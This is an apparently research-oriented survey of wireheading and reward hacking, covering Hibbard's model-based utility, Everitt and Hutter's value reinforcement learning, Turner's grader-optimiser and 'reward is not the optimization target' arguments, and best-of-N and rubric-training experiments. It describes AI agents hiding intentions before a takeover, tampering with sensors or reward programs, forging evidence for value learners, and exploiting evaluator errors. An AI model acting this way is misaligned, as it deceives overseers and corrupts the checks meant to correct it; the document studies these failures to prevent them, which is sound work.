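This is harder for the other agents. A prediction-seeking agent can't look out for danger without making prediction errors. A goal-seeking agent might first make itself safe by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and then use the box.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about AI systems trained by reward, and compares them with a bear that does tricks for fish until it realises that it can take the fish. An agent that maximises all its future reward may be dangerous even if it gains control of that reward, because anyone who could switch it off threatens the reward. It would therefore have reason to hide its intentions until it had a workable plan to take over. The argument assumes that the agent maximises reward over the long term, and whether training produces such agents is a separate question.

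### Judging the modelled world instead of the observations

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) traced the problem to utility functions that depend only on observations. He pointed out that people can judge how things are going without seeing them. He was confident that his dogs were resting happily in the kitchen, though he couldn't see or hear them, because he judged by his mental model of the world. Watching a film would change what he saw but not what he believed about his dogs.

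Hibbard proposed that an artificial agent should likewise compute utility in two steps:

1. Find the model q that maximises P(h | q) × P(q).
2. Calculate u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × U(h, z), summed over all possible state histories z.

Here h is the agent's history of actions and observations, and P(q) is the model's prior probability, which is higher for simpler models. Each z is a sequence of states that the world might have gone through to produce h. For the diamond robot, z includes the number of stones that are really in the tray. If the robot tapes a photograph of diamonds over its lens, the taping is part of its history. In the most probable z, the tray behind the photograph is empty, so the robot scores nothing.

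One of Hibbard's two examples amounts to guessing the position of a switch. The switch takes a random position every fourth step and otherwise stays where it is. At each step, the agent guesses the next position. It can watch the switch through a sensor or set the sensor's reading itself. If it watches, it is always right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the fourth, so its average chance of being right is 0.875.

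| The agent scores 1 when its guess matches | Watching the switch | Setting the reading itself |
|---|---|---|
| the sensor's reading | 0.875 | 1 |
| the switch in its model of the world | 0.875 | 0.5 |

The utility function of Hibbard's agent refers to the switch. If the agent set the sensor's reading itself, it would have to guess the switch's state at random, so it leaves the sensor alone. If its utility function referred to the reading instead, it could set the sensor to match each guess and score 1 every time.

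This protection depends on the agent having a reason to keep observing its environment. In Hibbard's other example, the agent must infer a hidden variable from two visible ones, and at each step there is a 1% chance that the usual sequence breaks, so old observations become less reliable. In a fully deterministic world, an agent with a perfect model could predict everything without looking, so it would neither gain nor lose by using the delusion box.

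The model also has to be accurate. In his later note, Hibbard gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair. An agent with a model that inaccurate would have serious problems long before wireheading became a concern.

The designers also have to say what the utility function refers to before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard suggests that they write a specification such as "John Smith is healthy", with descriptions and pictures that the agent can match to something in the model it learns. Until the model is good enough, the agent would follow a separate utility function that makes it learn. The specification might match nothing in the finished model, or several things. Hibbard supports his approach with examples rather than a general proof, and he accepts that it can't work when the designers know nothing about the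 environment.

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, prove a simple version of the claim as their Theorem 22. They divide the state of the world into an inner state, such as the position on a chessboard, and a delusion, which is whatever the agent's sensors do to the reward signal on its way in. If the utility function depends only on the inner state, then:

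Value of action a = Σ P(inner state | a) × U(inner state)

The delusion no longer appears in the formula, so the agent gains nothing by creating one. If a delusion can change the utility slightly, the agent has a similarly small incentive to create it.

Their Example 23 shows why U must depend only on the inner state. In this example, the utility function assigns each state the reward that the agent's sensors would report there. The function applies to states of the world, much as Hibbard recommends, yet it gives its highest score to any state in which the sensor is stuck at the maximum. An agent with this goal would falsify its reward even if its model of the world were perfectly accurate. Basing utility on a model therefore helps only if the utility function refers to the right part of the model.

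### Universal agents with other goals

Hibbard's examples contain a few true-or-false variables, whereas AIXI has to handle every computable environment. The usual form of AIXI, which *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses, maximises reward. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI to other goals by replacing the sum of rewards with any continuous utility function of the agent's whole history, and shows that an optimal policy always exists.

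A utility function is continuous in this sense if the difference that events can make to it shrinks towards zero the further in the future they are. Without that condition, there may be no best policy. In an example from the paper, an agent receives a reward of 1 − 1/t for taking a certain action for the first time at step t, and later rewards count as much as early ones. Acting at step 10 earns 0.9 and acting at step 100 earns 0.99. Waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing.

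Wyeth and Hutter also have to decide how to value a history that breaks off. Some of AIXI's hypotheses stop making predictions, so the probabilities of what comes next add up to less than 1. Researchers have often interpreted the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying. Wyeth and Hutter suggest treating it as ignorance, and show how an agent could then judge a policy by the worst future compatible with what it knows.

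The agent's choice can depend on whether the end of a history is interpreted as death or as ignorance. In another of their examples, a safe action brings a reward of 1 and a risky one brings 2, but the risky one has an even chance of ending the history before the reward arrives. The first step has a weight of ½, and each later step has half the weight of the one before. Always playing safe is worth ½ + ¼ + … = 1. If the end of the history means death, always taking the risk is worth 2/3, so the agent plays safe. If it means ignorance, and 1 is the lowest possible reward, the agent counts a reward of 1 for every missing step. Always taking the risk is then worth 4/3, so the agent prefers it.

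Part of Wyeth and Hutter's motivation is that an AIXI that maximises reward might seek power at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they chose. Another part is that designers may want to specify the goal directly. Their analysis, which they describe as exploratory, doesn't solve the delusion box problem, because continuity only limits how much the distant future can matter. A utility function that counts diamond-shaped patches in a camera image can be just as continuous as one that estimates the number of stones in the tray.

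### Goals that can only be pointed at

Designers could perhaps specify diamonds well enough for an agent to find them in its model. For a goal such as doing what people want, they can only give examples or feedback and hope the agent works out what they mean. Abram Demski distinguishes two problems on this basis in *Stable Pointers to Value II*. One, which he calls the "easy problem of wireheading", is the reward maximiser's incentive to hack whatever supplies its reward. Dewey's rule removes that incentive.

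The "hard problem" arises when the agent is uncertain about its own utility function. Suppose its goal is to do what a certain person wants, and it learns what that is by observing them. The agent then needs a measure of how much the person likes a plan, and Demski warns that it can usually manipulate this measure. It might change the person's wishes, or the evidence from which it infers them, while still following Dewey's rule exactly.

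*Value learners and wireheading* uses a sandwich-delivery drone to show why an uncertain agent can't just use its present estimate of its utility function. Suppose the drone thinks two addresses are equally likely, so its present utility function gives half credit for delivery to either. Flying to one at random is worth 0.5. Asking first is also worth 0.5, because the present function would still give half credit for the delivery that followed. Asking is worth more only if the drone judges the delivery by the utility function it will have after hearing the answer, which gives full credit for the right address.

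But if the drone judges by its later utility function, it may also have a reason to influence the answer. By forging a message that names the nearer address, it would earn full credit for a shorter flight. *value learners and wireheading* argues that value learning doesn't permit wireheading in the traditional sense, because updating the utility function is an abstract process rather than a physical one. Even if that is true, the evidence used in the update is physical, and the drone can tamper with it.

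*Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) describes the general difficulty with agents that update their values while they work. An agent needs some values to do anything, including learn, and those values have many opportunities to bias what it learns next.

One response is to build the approval-directed agents that Demski describes. They choose each action by how much a human would approve of it, instead of planning to maximise approval overall. Designers then have to establish whether they can trust the agent's learned model of human approval, and keep such agents competitive with agents that plan ahead.

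### Treating reward as evidence

Everitt and Hutter leave the agent's planning as it is and constrain how it learns. In their scheme, value reinforcement learning, the agent is supposed to maximise an unknown utility function, and reward is evidence about that function. A human judge who has the utility function looks at the result of the agent's action and gives a reward equal to that result's utility. The agent receives the reward through its sensors, which it may have altered.

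This change in the meaning of reward is not enough by itself. In one of Everitt and Hutter's examples, a chess-playing agent assigns probability 2/3 to the hypothesis that the judge scores a loss as −1 and 1/3 to the hypothesis that the judge scores it as 1. Under both hypotheses, a neutral position scores 0. If the agent considers losing on purpose with its sensor stuck at 1, it predicts that it will see a reward of 1 after the loss. Only the less likely hypothesis can explain that reward, so the agent expects to become certain that losing is good and values the plan at 1. Everitt and Hutter prove that, without a further constraint, such an agent assigns each action the same value that a reward maximiser would.

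Their constraint compares two predictions that the agent can make about any state: how likely each reward is to appear on its sensor, and how likely the judge would be to give that reward, given the agent's current beliefs about the judge's utility function. The agent may take an action only if the two predictions agree in every state the action might lead to. With the sensor stuck at 1, the agent is certain that it will see a 1 but thinks there is only a one-in-three chance that the judge would give 1 for a loss, so the constraint forbids the plan.

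| Plan | Value without the constraint | Does the constraint allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a neutral position, honest sensor | 0 | Yes |
| Lose, honest sensor | 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3 | Yes |
| Lose, sensor stuck at 1 | 1 | No |

The constrained agent chooses the neutral position. It can still learn from the reward it receives, but it can't take an action that it expects to push its beliefs in a particular direction. Everitt and Hutter adapted this requirement from a principle of Armstrong's, and they compare it to checking the fridge for milk. Deciding to look shouldn't change your estimate of whether there is milk inside, although seeing milk should. Holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes while you look would break the rule.

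Under the constraint, the value of an action reduces to:

V(a) = Σ P(s | a) × P(u) × u(s), summed over all states s and candidate utility functions u

The reward no longer appears in the formula. The designers don't need to list forbidden tricks or work out from the agent's internal representations when it has deluded itself. The two predictions must still agree whenever the sensor is accurate, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how to ensure this in general and what happens if they agree only approximately. Their results also cover only a single action followed by a single reward.

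They tried the scheme in a simulation with 20 states and ten candidate utility functions. Two states known to be honest were enough to set up the agent's beliefs. A reward maximiser always chose to have its sensor stuck at the highest reward. Under most settings, the constraint left the other agent only honest states to choose from. The simulation confirms that the mathematics can be implemented in code, but it is too simple to show whether a practical system could satisfy the assumptions.

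The constraint removes the incentive for delusion but does not fully prevent it. In the neutral chess position, a sensor stuck at 0 would pass the test, because both hypotheses predict a reward of 0. A more serious gap arises if the candidates include the utility function from Example 23, which values whatever the sensor shows. That function fits every reward the agent could see, genuine or falsified, so no reward can refute it. Everitt and Hutter suggest that its prior probability may be too low to affect the agent's choices.

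Demski finds a similar gap when an agent learns its goal from labelled examples. Suppose people show a system many examples of building and not building bridges. If the system learns to classify camera images, it can satisfy its goal by playing a video of bridge-building in front of the camera. The system does better if it first builds a model of the world and then learns which states of the model count as building a bridge, because playing a video doesn't produce a physical bridge.

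A system that learns from labelled examples might conclude that "building a bridge" means being one of the situations that people labelled as bridge-building during its training. This hypothesis fits the examples at least as well as the intended one, and more negative examples can't correct it because it always agrees with the labels. To separate the two hypotheses, Demski suggests asking people to judge imaginary cases in worlds where nobody is labelling anything. This would require the system to explain its model of the world in terms that people understand.

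### Tampering with the function or with its inputs

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) later separated tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs. An agent tampers with the function by rewriting the program that computes its reward, or by distorting the human feedback that trains the program. It tampers with the inputs by falsifying the information the program receives about the state of the world. Demski's easy problem corresponds to rewriting the program, his hard problem to distorting the feedback, and the delusion box to falsifying the inputs.

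Everitt and colleagues associate "wireheading" with changes to the reward program or its output, whereas *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) uses it only for tampering with the observation channel.

To find out where an agent has a reason to interfere, Everitt and colleagues draw causal influence diagrams. These show the agent's decisions, the quantity it maximises and the other relevant facts, with arrows for what can affect what. For a diamond robot that an outside program rewards by looking at camera images, the diagram would run:

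robot's action → stones in the tray → camera image → reward

The diagram would also have an arrow straight from the action to the image, because the robot can cover the lens. A robot can have an incentive to influence something as a means to reward only if that thing is on a path of arrows from one of the robot's actions to the reward. The image is on such a path, so the diagram doesn't rule out an incentive to tamper with it.

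If the robot maximises the number of stones and uses the image only to decide what to do next, the image can affect the stones only through the robot's later actions. Everitt and colleagues show that the robot's only reason to influence the image is then to make it more informative about something else. Hibbard's agents are in this position, which explains why they keep their sensors accurate.

An arrow in a diagram means only that one thing can affect another, so a diagram can prove that an incentive is absent but can't prove that one is present. The proof can also be wrong if the diagram is missing an arrow. If an engineer overlooks the robot's ability to influence the person who gives it feedback, the diagram will wrongly rule out an incentive to manipulate that person. Everitt and colleagues model agents that act in the same environment where their rewards are computed. They expect many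 of the results to carry over to agents that gather data and learn in separate phases, but leave the details to later work.

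## Does searching for highly rated plans serve the goal or the rating?

An evaluator can give a bad plan a high score even if nobody has tampered with the evaluator or falsified its inputs. All evaluators make mistakes, and an agent that compares many plans will probably come across some of them. In 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that a common design for AI systems gives the agent a reason to look for these mistakes.

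### Turner's two children

In this design, an actor proposes plans and an evaluator scores them. The diamond robot's actor might propose running the press all night, and its evaluator would estimate how many diamonds that would make. The designers have to build a good enough evaluator and train the actor to find the plans the evaluator rates highest.

Turner objects that an actor trained this way aims at high scores, and makes diamonds only while doing so earns the highest score. If some bizarre plan would cause the evaluator to return an enormous score by mistake, the actor has a strong incentive to find it. Turner calls such an agent a grader-optimiser.

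The evaluator doesn't have to exist physically. An agent might look for the plan that Albert Einstein would rate highest if he thought about it for a while. Nobody can tamper with Einstein, but the agent could still succeed by finding a plan that would have misled him into rating it highly. Dewey's rule, which has the agent use its evaluator instead of predicting the evaluator's later output, doesn't prevent this, because an intact evaluator can still be wrong about a plan.

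Turner illustrates the argument with a mother whose son has been goofing off at school. She can make him an "evaluation-child", who cares about doing whatever she would rate as working hard and behaving well, or a "value-child", who cares about working hard and behaving well.

At first the two behave alike. Evaluation-child chooses plans by consulting his mental model of his mother. As he gets to know her better, he notices that she has a crush on the gym teacher and that she unwittingly gives higher marks to plans that involve being near the gym, so he works a little less and spends more time there. Once he is much smarter, he discovers that drawing strange symbols on a blackboard with his head tilted at 63 degrees makes his model of her return 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. Value-child has no reason to draw the symbols, because drawing them isn't hard work.

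Turner doesn't expect simpler goals to help. Even an evaluator of plans for moving a single strawberry would have to withstand every plan a very intelligent agent could devise. He was about 95% confident that nobody would train an evaluator that was secure against an agent as intelligent as the actor, and about 90% confident even if the evaluator was somewhat smarter. These are personal estimates that he doesn't derive from anything.

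He accepts that some evaluators can't be exploited, such as one that gives 1 to sitting on a certain chair and chewing gum in a prescribed way, and 0 to everything else. His argument concerns plans that the designers couldn't have written themselves. He also exempts ordinary choices that involve a rating. Someone who thinks of five things to do with their brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is not a grader-optimiser. That person would be one if their only goal in life were to find the plan they would rate as the most fun.

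### What selection does to errors

Picking the highest-scoring plan favours plans with errors that raise their scores, even when nobody is looking for such errors. Suppose each plan's score is its true value plus an error, where the two are independent and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Value and error then contribute equally to high scores, so a plan that scores s has a true value of s/2 on average. The top-scoring plan out of 10 scores about 2.2 on average and has an average true value of about 1.1. With 1,000 plans, these averages rise to about 4.6 and 2.3.

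Searching more plans is still worthwhile here because it doubles the true value of the chosen plan, but it also doubles the gap between that plan's score and its true value. This overestimate is called the optimiser's curse, and it arises even though the errors average zero across all plans.

The standard remedy is to shrink each score according to how unreliable it is. If every score is equally unreliable, halving them all can stop the agent from expecting too much of its chosen plan, but it will still choose the same one. Shrinking can change the choice when reliability varies. Suppose plans' true values have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A familiar plan scores 2, with an error standard deviation of 0.5, and an unfamiliar plan scores 3, with an error standard deviation of 2. The shrunken scores are 2/1.25 = 1.6 and 3/5 = 0.6, so the agent picks the familiar plan. Turner points out that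 the agent's estimates of reliability can be wrong too, and that a wide search will tend to find the plans for which they are most wrong.

The results are worse if a few errors are very large. Suppose one plan in 1,000 happens to trigger a bug that adds 20 to its score, whatever the plan is worth:

| Plans searched | Score, no bug | Value, no bug | Score, with bug | Value, with bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
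| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 14.6 | 1.0 |

A search of 10 plans has a 1% chance of including one that triggers the bug, compared with 63% for a search of 1,000. A plan that triggers the bug is chosen however mediocre it is. On average, the wider search now finds slightly worse plans than the narrower one, although their scores are six times as high.

A single bug that adds a fixed amount to a plan's rating does limited damage, because a much larger search would find many plans that trigger it and pick the best of those. Heavy-tailed errors, whose extreme values are rare but much more common than under a bell curve, don't have this limit. If true values and errors both follow a standard bell curve, a score of 10 most likely comes from a value near 5 and an error near 5, because two draws of 5 are far more likely than one draw of 10. Suppose instead that the errors are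 heavy-tailed, with one in 100 exceeding 5 and one in 1,000 exceeding 10. A true value above 5 still occurs in only about one plan in 3.5 million, so a plan that scores 10 is almost certainly an ordinary plan with a huge error.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study an agent that accepts only plans scoring above some threshold, and prove what happens as the threshold rises indefinitely. If the errors in the scores are heavy-tailed and the true values are sufficiently less so, the expected true value of an accepted plan falls back to the average for all plans, so in the limit the search achieves nothing. If the errors have light enough tails and true value has no upper limit, the expected value grows without bound. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

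Both results assume that errors are independent of true value, which Kwa and colleagues say seems to be false in practice. They also tested two reward models, neural networks trained on people's judgements to predict how good a response is. The scores for thousands of random and machine-written texts looked mostly light-tailed, although those for one set of random texts were ambiguous. A direct search for high-scoring nonsense found only modest scores. This is mildly reassuring about those two models, but it is weak evidence about how later ones behave.

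### Scoring the prediction or the result

Value-child also has to judge plans before he carries them out, and his judgement can be wrong. In the discussion of Turner's argument, a commenter distinguished grader-optimisers from other agents by splitting the evaluator into a part that predicts a plan's outcome and a part that scores outcomes. A grader-optimiser tries to get a high score for the predicted outcome, whereas an agent that tries to get a high score for the real outcome is not a grader-optimiser, even if it plans with the same two parts.

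Suppose the diamond robot's predictor has a fault. It predicts that running the press backwards would produce 1,000 diamonds, when it would actually produce none. Running the press forwards produces 10.

| What the robot aims at | If it doesn't know about the fault | If it learns about the fault |
|---|---|---|
| A high score for its plan | Runs the press backwards | Runs the press backwards |
| Diamonds | Runs the press backwards | Corrects the prediction and runs the press forwards |

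Aiming at the result therefore helps only when the agent discovers the error, or at least suspects it. Another commenter imagined value-child reading popular neuroscience, concluding that brain surgery would make him less distractible, and dying when a friend operated on him. Turner agreed that value-child could make such a mistake, but claimed that he would want to avoid it, whereas evaluation-child looks for plans that his evaluator overrates.

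Turner also expects a sensible agent to consider only a few plans and to avoid lines of thought that might fool it. Wei Dai, another writer on AI safety, was less confident, because people think roughly as Turner describes and still fall into cults and crazy ideologies, sometimes ones they invented themselves while sincerely trying to answer hard questions. Dai suspected that an AI as capable as a whole society would have to search as much as a society does, and would run into dangerous ideas at least as often.

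### Can an instilled value be wrong in the same way?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, accepted that an agent might trick its evaluator but disagreed that designers should therefore avoid evaluators. He asked how the mother would produce value-child in the first place. She might instead get "almost-value-child", who values doing challenging things and enrols in harder and harder courses while his grades get worse.

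A diamond robot could likewise come to value pictures of diamonds if it once held one up to the camera and its trainers rewarded it by mistake. Shah argued that both designs depend on judging the agent's plans accurately, because trainers who can't do that will instil the wrong values. If they can, they already have the robust evaluator that a grader-optimiser needs.

A commenter replied that the designers of a grader-optimiser have to make it aim at the evaluator's score and also give it an evaluator that it can't exploit. In the commenter's view, an agent that values diamonds only has to end up with the right aim, and it will then use its own intelligence to avoid being fooled. Turner added that values don't have to be perfect. A person can, for example, love their mother for decades without having an exactly correct version of that love.

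Shah acknowledged that his argument is loose at one point, because judging plans well 80% of the time might be enough to instil a value, while a grader-optimiser might need an evaluator that is right more than 99% of the time. Trainers who instil a value also need to judge accurately only what the agent does during training, whereas a grader-optimiser's evaluator has to be accurate about every plan the agent ever comes up with, including after the agent has become much smarter. This seems to be an advantage for value-child. Shah countered that it isn't obviously safe to let any agent become smarter unsupervised, and that a good evaluator would reject plans that made the agent smarter without improving the evaluator to match.

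He also saw an advantage in grader-optimisers. Designers who don't yet know whether they want diamonds or sapphires can build an evaluator that gives its highest score to plans for helping them decide. With an agent that values things directly, they have to choose what to reward in training.

Shah and the commenter eventually agreed that neither design was obviously better, though the commenter still leaned towards instilling values. Turner's argument shows that a grader-optimiser has a reason, which value-child lacks, to seek out errors. But this isn't enough to support his advice to give up on grader-optimisers altogether, because a capable agent with a mistaken value could do just as much harm without looking for errors.

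### Can designers do without the search?

Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI systems on human feedback, objected that searching for high-scoring plans may be too useful to abandon. Engineers might build it into a powerful system, or the system might learn to think this way. Christiano knew of no safe algorithm that could replace it. He thought the closest thing to a workable approach was to keep the search but use a utility function that gives the agent no reason to disempower humanity.

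Turner replied that he objected to making the score the agent's aim and to searching through all possible plans, not to planning itself. He also considered an exhaustive search wasteful, because the agent has to spend effort defending its evaluator against its own search. Dai worried that an AI that searched less thoroughly would lose out to one that searched more.

The selection example partly supports Christiano. When the evaluator's errors are light-tailed, a search of 1,000 plans finds one worth twice as much as a search of 10 does, even though half of every high score is error. When the errors are heavy-tailed, the extra search can be useless. So whether designers can give up a wide search without losing much depends partly on what kind of errors their evaluator makes, which they can measure to some extent.

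Christiano also saw no reason why plans that fool an evaluator should be dangerous if the evaluator only scores plans inside the agent's head. Turner answered that open-ended tasks offer more ways to fool a judge. A real situation can play on someone's insecurities in a way that a position in a video game hardly can. This explains why an evaluator of real-world plans would be easier to fool, but it doesn't show that the plans that fool it would be harmful rather than useless.

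### Language models and their reward models

Researchers can use language models to test what happens when selection gets stronger. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N responses to the same prompt, and a program picks the one that a reward model scores highest. Developers can also train the language model to write responses that score well. If researchers can check quality separately, such as against a known correct answer, they can see whether quality improves as the score rises.

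In best-of-N sampling, the language model needn't aim at a high score, because the program selects a response after the responses are written. These experiments therefore measure how selection affects errors. They can't confirm Turner's claims about an agent's motives, but they show that an evaluator's mistakes can determine the result even when no agent is looking for them.

In 2023 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found that the gap between a reward model's score and true quality grows predictably as optimisation gets stronger, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). In 2024 Jacek Karwowski and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulated environments, where true results got worse as the reward kept rising. Their geometric explanation is that an agent that keeps raising an imperfect reward eventually reaches the limits of what its environment allows, and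 the only changes that would still raise the reward may then make the true result worse.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes four possible curves for true quality: it may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Where quality rises and then falls, the paper calls the turning point the "hacking threshold".

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain the curves as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. With two responses, the kind of answer that scores better on average has the advantage. With thousands, the kind with more widely spread scores does, because its best example is likely to lie further out. If both kinds have normally distributed scores and wrong answers score lower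 on average but vary more, the best wrong answer catches up at roughly:

N* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

Here μ_c and μ_w are the average scores of correct and wrong answers, and σ_c and σ_w are their standard deviations. If correct answers score 1.5 points higher on average, σ_c is 1 and σ_w is 1.5, then N* is about 90. Well beyond that number, generating more answers makes the program more likely to pick a wrong one.

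To see whether real reward models behave this way, Yano and colleagues used six of them to score an existing collection of answers to mathematics and programming problems. The collection covers 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model, with 10,000 answers for each. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more, a combination that makes accuracy rise and then fall as N grows. In the experiments, accuracy often improved more slowly with N than it would have with a perfect selector, and in some cases it levelled off or declined. The results cover only problems with checkable answers, so they may not apply to essays or advice.

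Training against an evaluator can cause the same reversal. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a model trained on medical questions with rewards based on a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. During training, the researchers tested the model on a separate set of difficult health questions and recorded both the training evaluator's score and a "gold" score that stood for true quality. Both rose at first. Around step 240, the gold score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the evaluator's score kept rising to 72%. By step 600, the model was worse than at step 240. In a similar run on science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

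Quality sometimes stalls instead of falling as the rating rises. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) found that training against reward models that score each step of a solution produced near-perfect scores while answer accuracy stagnated. Part of the gain in score came from changes in style. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reported a case in which a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses that contained apologies, and the language model kept apologising until training collapsed.

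### Would a better evaluator solve the problem?

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, thought Turner was really arguing against simple, unchanging evaluators that face an enormous range of plans. An evaluator could instead compare each plan with a billion graded patterns and take a weighted average, so a few wrong grades would hardly matter. It could also mark a plan down for seeming sketchy, whatever its predicted results.

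Like Shah, Byrnes thought that direct values only hid the conflict. If a designer and an agent understand "diamond" differently, the agent may find what it considers a brilliant way to make diamonds but the designer considers a loophole. After talking to Byrnes, Turner attributed much of the disagreement to his own unclear writing. He clarified that he was criticising agents whose main or only aim is a high score, not all agents that contain an evaluator.

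Studies of reward models partly support Byrnes. *Reward Under Attack*, summarising earlier work, reports that larger reward models delay the decline in quality but don't prevent it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that repeatedly retraining a reward model on new human feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less than the last. It adds that evaluators with better reasoning are not necessarily harder to exploit. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that combining several reward models also reduces the problem without eliminating it, and proposes a more pessimistic way to select responses with a single reward model.

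These results are evidence against the idea that a few upgrades would make an evaluator safe to optimise against without limit. They don't refute Byrnes, because none of these reward models is close to the evaluator he had in mind. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* proposes a reward model that is closer to it. This model keeps adapting to the language model's internal state during training, so that the language model can't keep exploiting one fixed pattern.

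Developers can also select less aggressively. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this on models that control robots. The program chose randomly among 75 candidate actions, favouring those with high scores, instead of always taking the top-scoring one. This brought only a modest improvement across 60 test cases, each repeated ten times. No single setting was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding breaking safety rules across all the kinds of evaluator error tested.

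## Does training by reward produce an agent that pursues reward?

Best-of-N sampling uses scores to choose between responses, whereas training by reward uses them to adjust the policy that makes later choices. Researchers disagree about whether an agent trained this way comes to pursue reward. Much of the disagreement is about what a single adjustment does.

### One update, step by step

Suppose the diamond robot can only run its press or stay idle, and it gets a reward of 1 for running the press and 0 for staying idle. Its policy contains two adjustable numbers, θ₁ for running and θ₂ for idling, and turns them into probabilities:

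p(run) = e^θ₁ / (e^θ₁ + e^θ₂)

Both numbers start at 0, so each action has a probability of 0.5. The engineers want to adjust them to raise the average reward, J. Below, ∇ means the rate at which a quantity changes as the adjustable numbers change:

1. The average reward is J = Σ p(a) × r(a), summed over the actions.
2. The rewards themselves don't depend on θ, so ∇J = Σ r(a) × ∇p(a).
3. By the rules of calculus, ∇p(a) = p(a) × ∇log p(a), so ∇J = Σ p(a) × r(a) × ∇log p(a).
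4. The last sum is an average over the actions the policy takes, so a single trial gives an estimate of it. After each trial, the algorithm therefore adds α × r × ∇log p(a) to θ, where α is the step size.

For this policy, ∇log p(run) is 1 − p(run) for θ₁ and −p(idle) for θ₂. Suppose the robot happens to run the press, and the step size is 0.1. The algorithm raises θ₁ by 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05 and lowers θ₂ by the same amount. The new probability of running the press is 1/(1 + e^−0.1), or about 0.525.

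A different reward for the same action would have changed the probability by a different amount:

| Reward for running the press | New probability of running it |
|---|---|
| −1 | 0.475 |
| 0 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.525 |
| 10 | 0.731 |

The reward scales the change and sets its direction. In practice, the algorithm usually subtracts an average reward first, so an action has to earn more than the average to become more likely. The reward doesn't appear in the formula for p(run), so the robot doesn't use it when choosing. Ronald Williams published the basic version of this kind of method, called a policy-gradient method, in 1992 under the name REINFORCE. Developers have widely used a refinement of it, PPO, on language models.

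A planner that predicts reward would run the press every time without needing any trials, because it would predict a reward of 1 for running the press and 0 for idling. If the engineers announced that idling would now earn the reward, the planner would stop the press at once, but the policy-gradient robot would carry on as before until it had tried idling often enough for the updates to change its behaviour.

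### Turner's argument

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argued that people routinely mistake the robot with the adjusted policy for the planner. He wrote his doctorate on reinforcement learning theory and says he made the same mistake.

Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can have only one. Such a diamond robot would choose a counter reading of 100 and no diamonds over ten diamonds with the counter unplugged. The definition is about behaviour, so an agent can satisfy it without representing reward internally.

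Alex Turner's essay "Reward is not the optimization target" claims that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning won't come to value reward for its own sake as their main aim. It also argues that a reward function isn't a kind of utility function, because a reward only strengthens whatever computations led to it. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods.

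Turner's main example is a robot that puts rubbish in a bin while a person presses a button to reward it. When the robot acts, its network is probably processing information about rubbish and bins, so the updates from reward strengthen tendencies such as grabbing rubbish that comes into view. If the robot later learns what the button does, it can predict that pressing it would make it press the button more often in future, but nothing in its training has made that result attractive to it. Turner's colleague Quintin Pope remarked that the robot might still want control of the button to stop people from changing its values, which would be a reason to seek power rather than reward.

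Turner also gave a reason for the robot to avoid the button. If the robot already aims to clear rubbish and foresees that pressing the button would turn it into a button-presser, it will expect less rubbish to get cleared. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent rejects a harmful rewrite by the same reasoning. This reasoning requires a settled goal and enough foresight for the robot to predict its own training, and Turner's argument doesn't show that policy-gradient training produces either.

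Turner argued that selecting for agents that get high reward need not produce agents that aim at reward, because evolution selected for reproductive success without producing animals that aim at reproductive success as such. Training also selects as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward as it does for reward itself. If a robot gets reward only for reaching a certain object, and that object is the only red one around, training selects as strongly for reaching red objects as for getting reward.

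### What the convergence theorems require

Some theorems guarantee that a reinforcement-learning algorithm will eventually find the policy with the highest reward. Turner discusses value iteration, which keeps a table of how valuable each situation is and repeatedly passes value back from each situation to those that can lead to it. If there is a huge reward on the other side of the world, its value eventually reaches the entry for the agent's present position, and the agent goes to collect it.

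Turner argued that if such a theorem applied to people, they would inevitably learn to cross the world for cocaine. The theorems assume that the algorithm takes account of every situation and action, but an agent that tried everything in the real world would soon kill itself. Byrnes added that designers would have to build an agent that can decide against dropping an anvil on its head, and that the same ability would let it decide against trying an addictive drug.

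So the theorems don't prove that a practical agent will end up maximising reward, but they don't prove the opposite either. The point about fatal experiments is weaker for software, because a program that trains on simulated tasks can make millions of attempts and start again after every disaster. It may well find ways to interfere with its reward.

### Is it true by definition?

Dewey took reinforcement learning to produce reward maximisers by definition, and that definition is still in use. In 2026 slides on reinforcement learning and human motivation, de Font Reaulx defines an ideal reinforcement-learning agent as one that maximises the expected discounted sum of its rewards. A definition of an ideal agent doesn't settle what an actual training run produces. Turner objects to Dewey that finding this out requires examining the updates.

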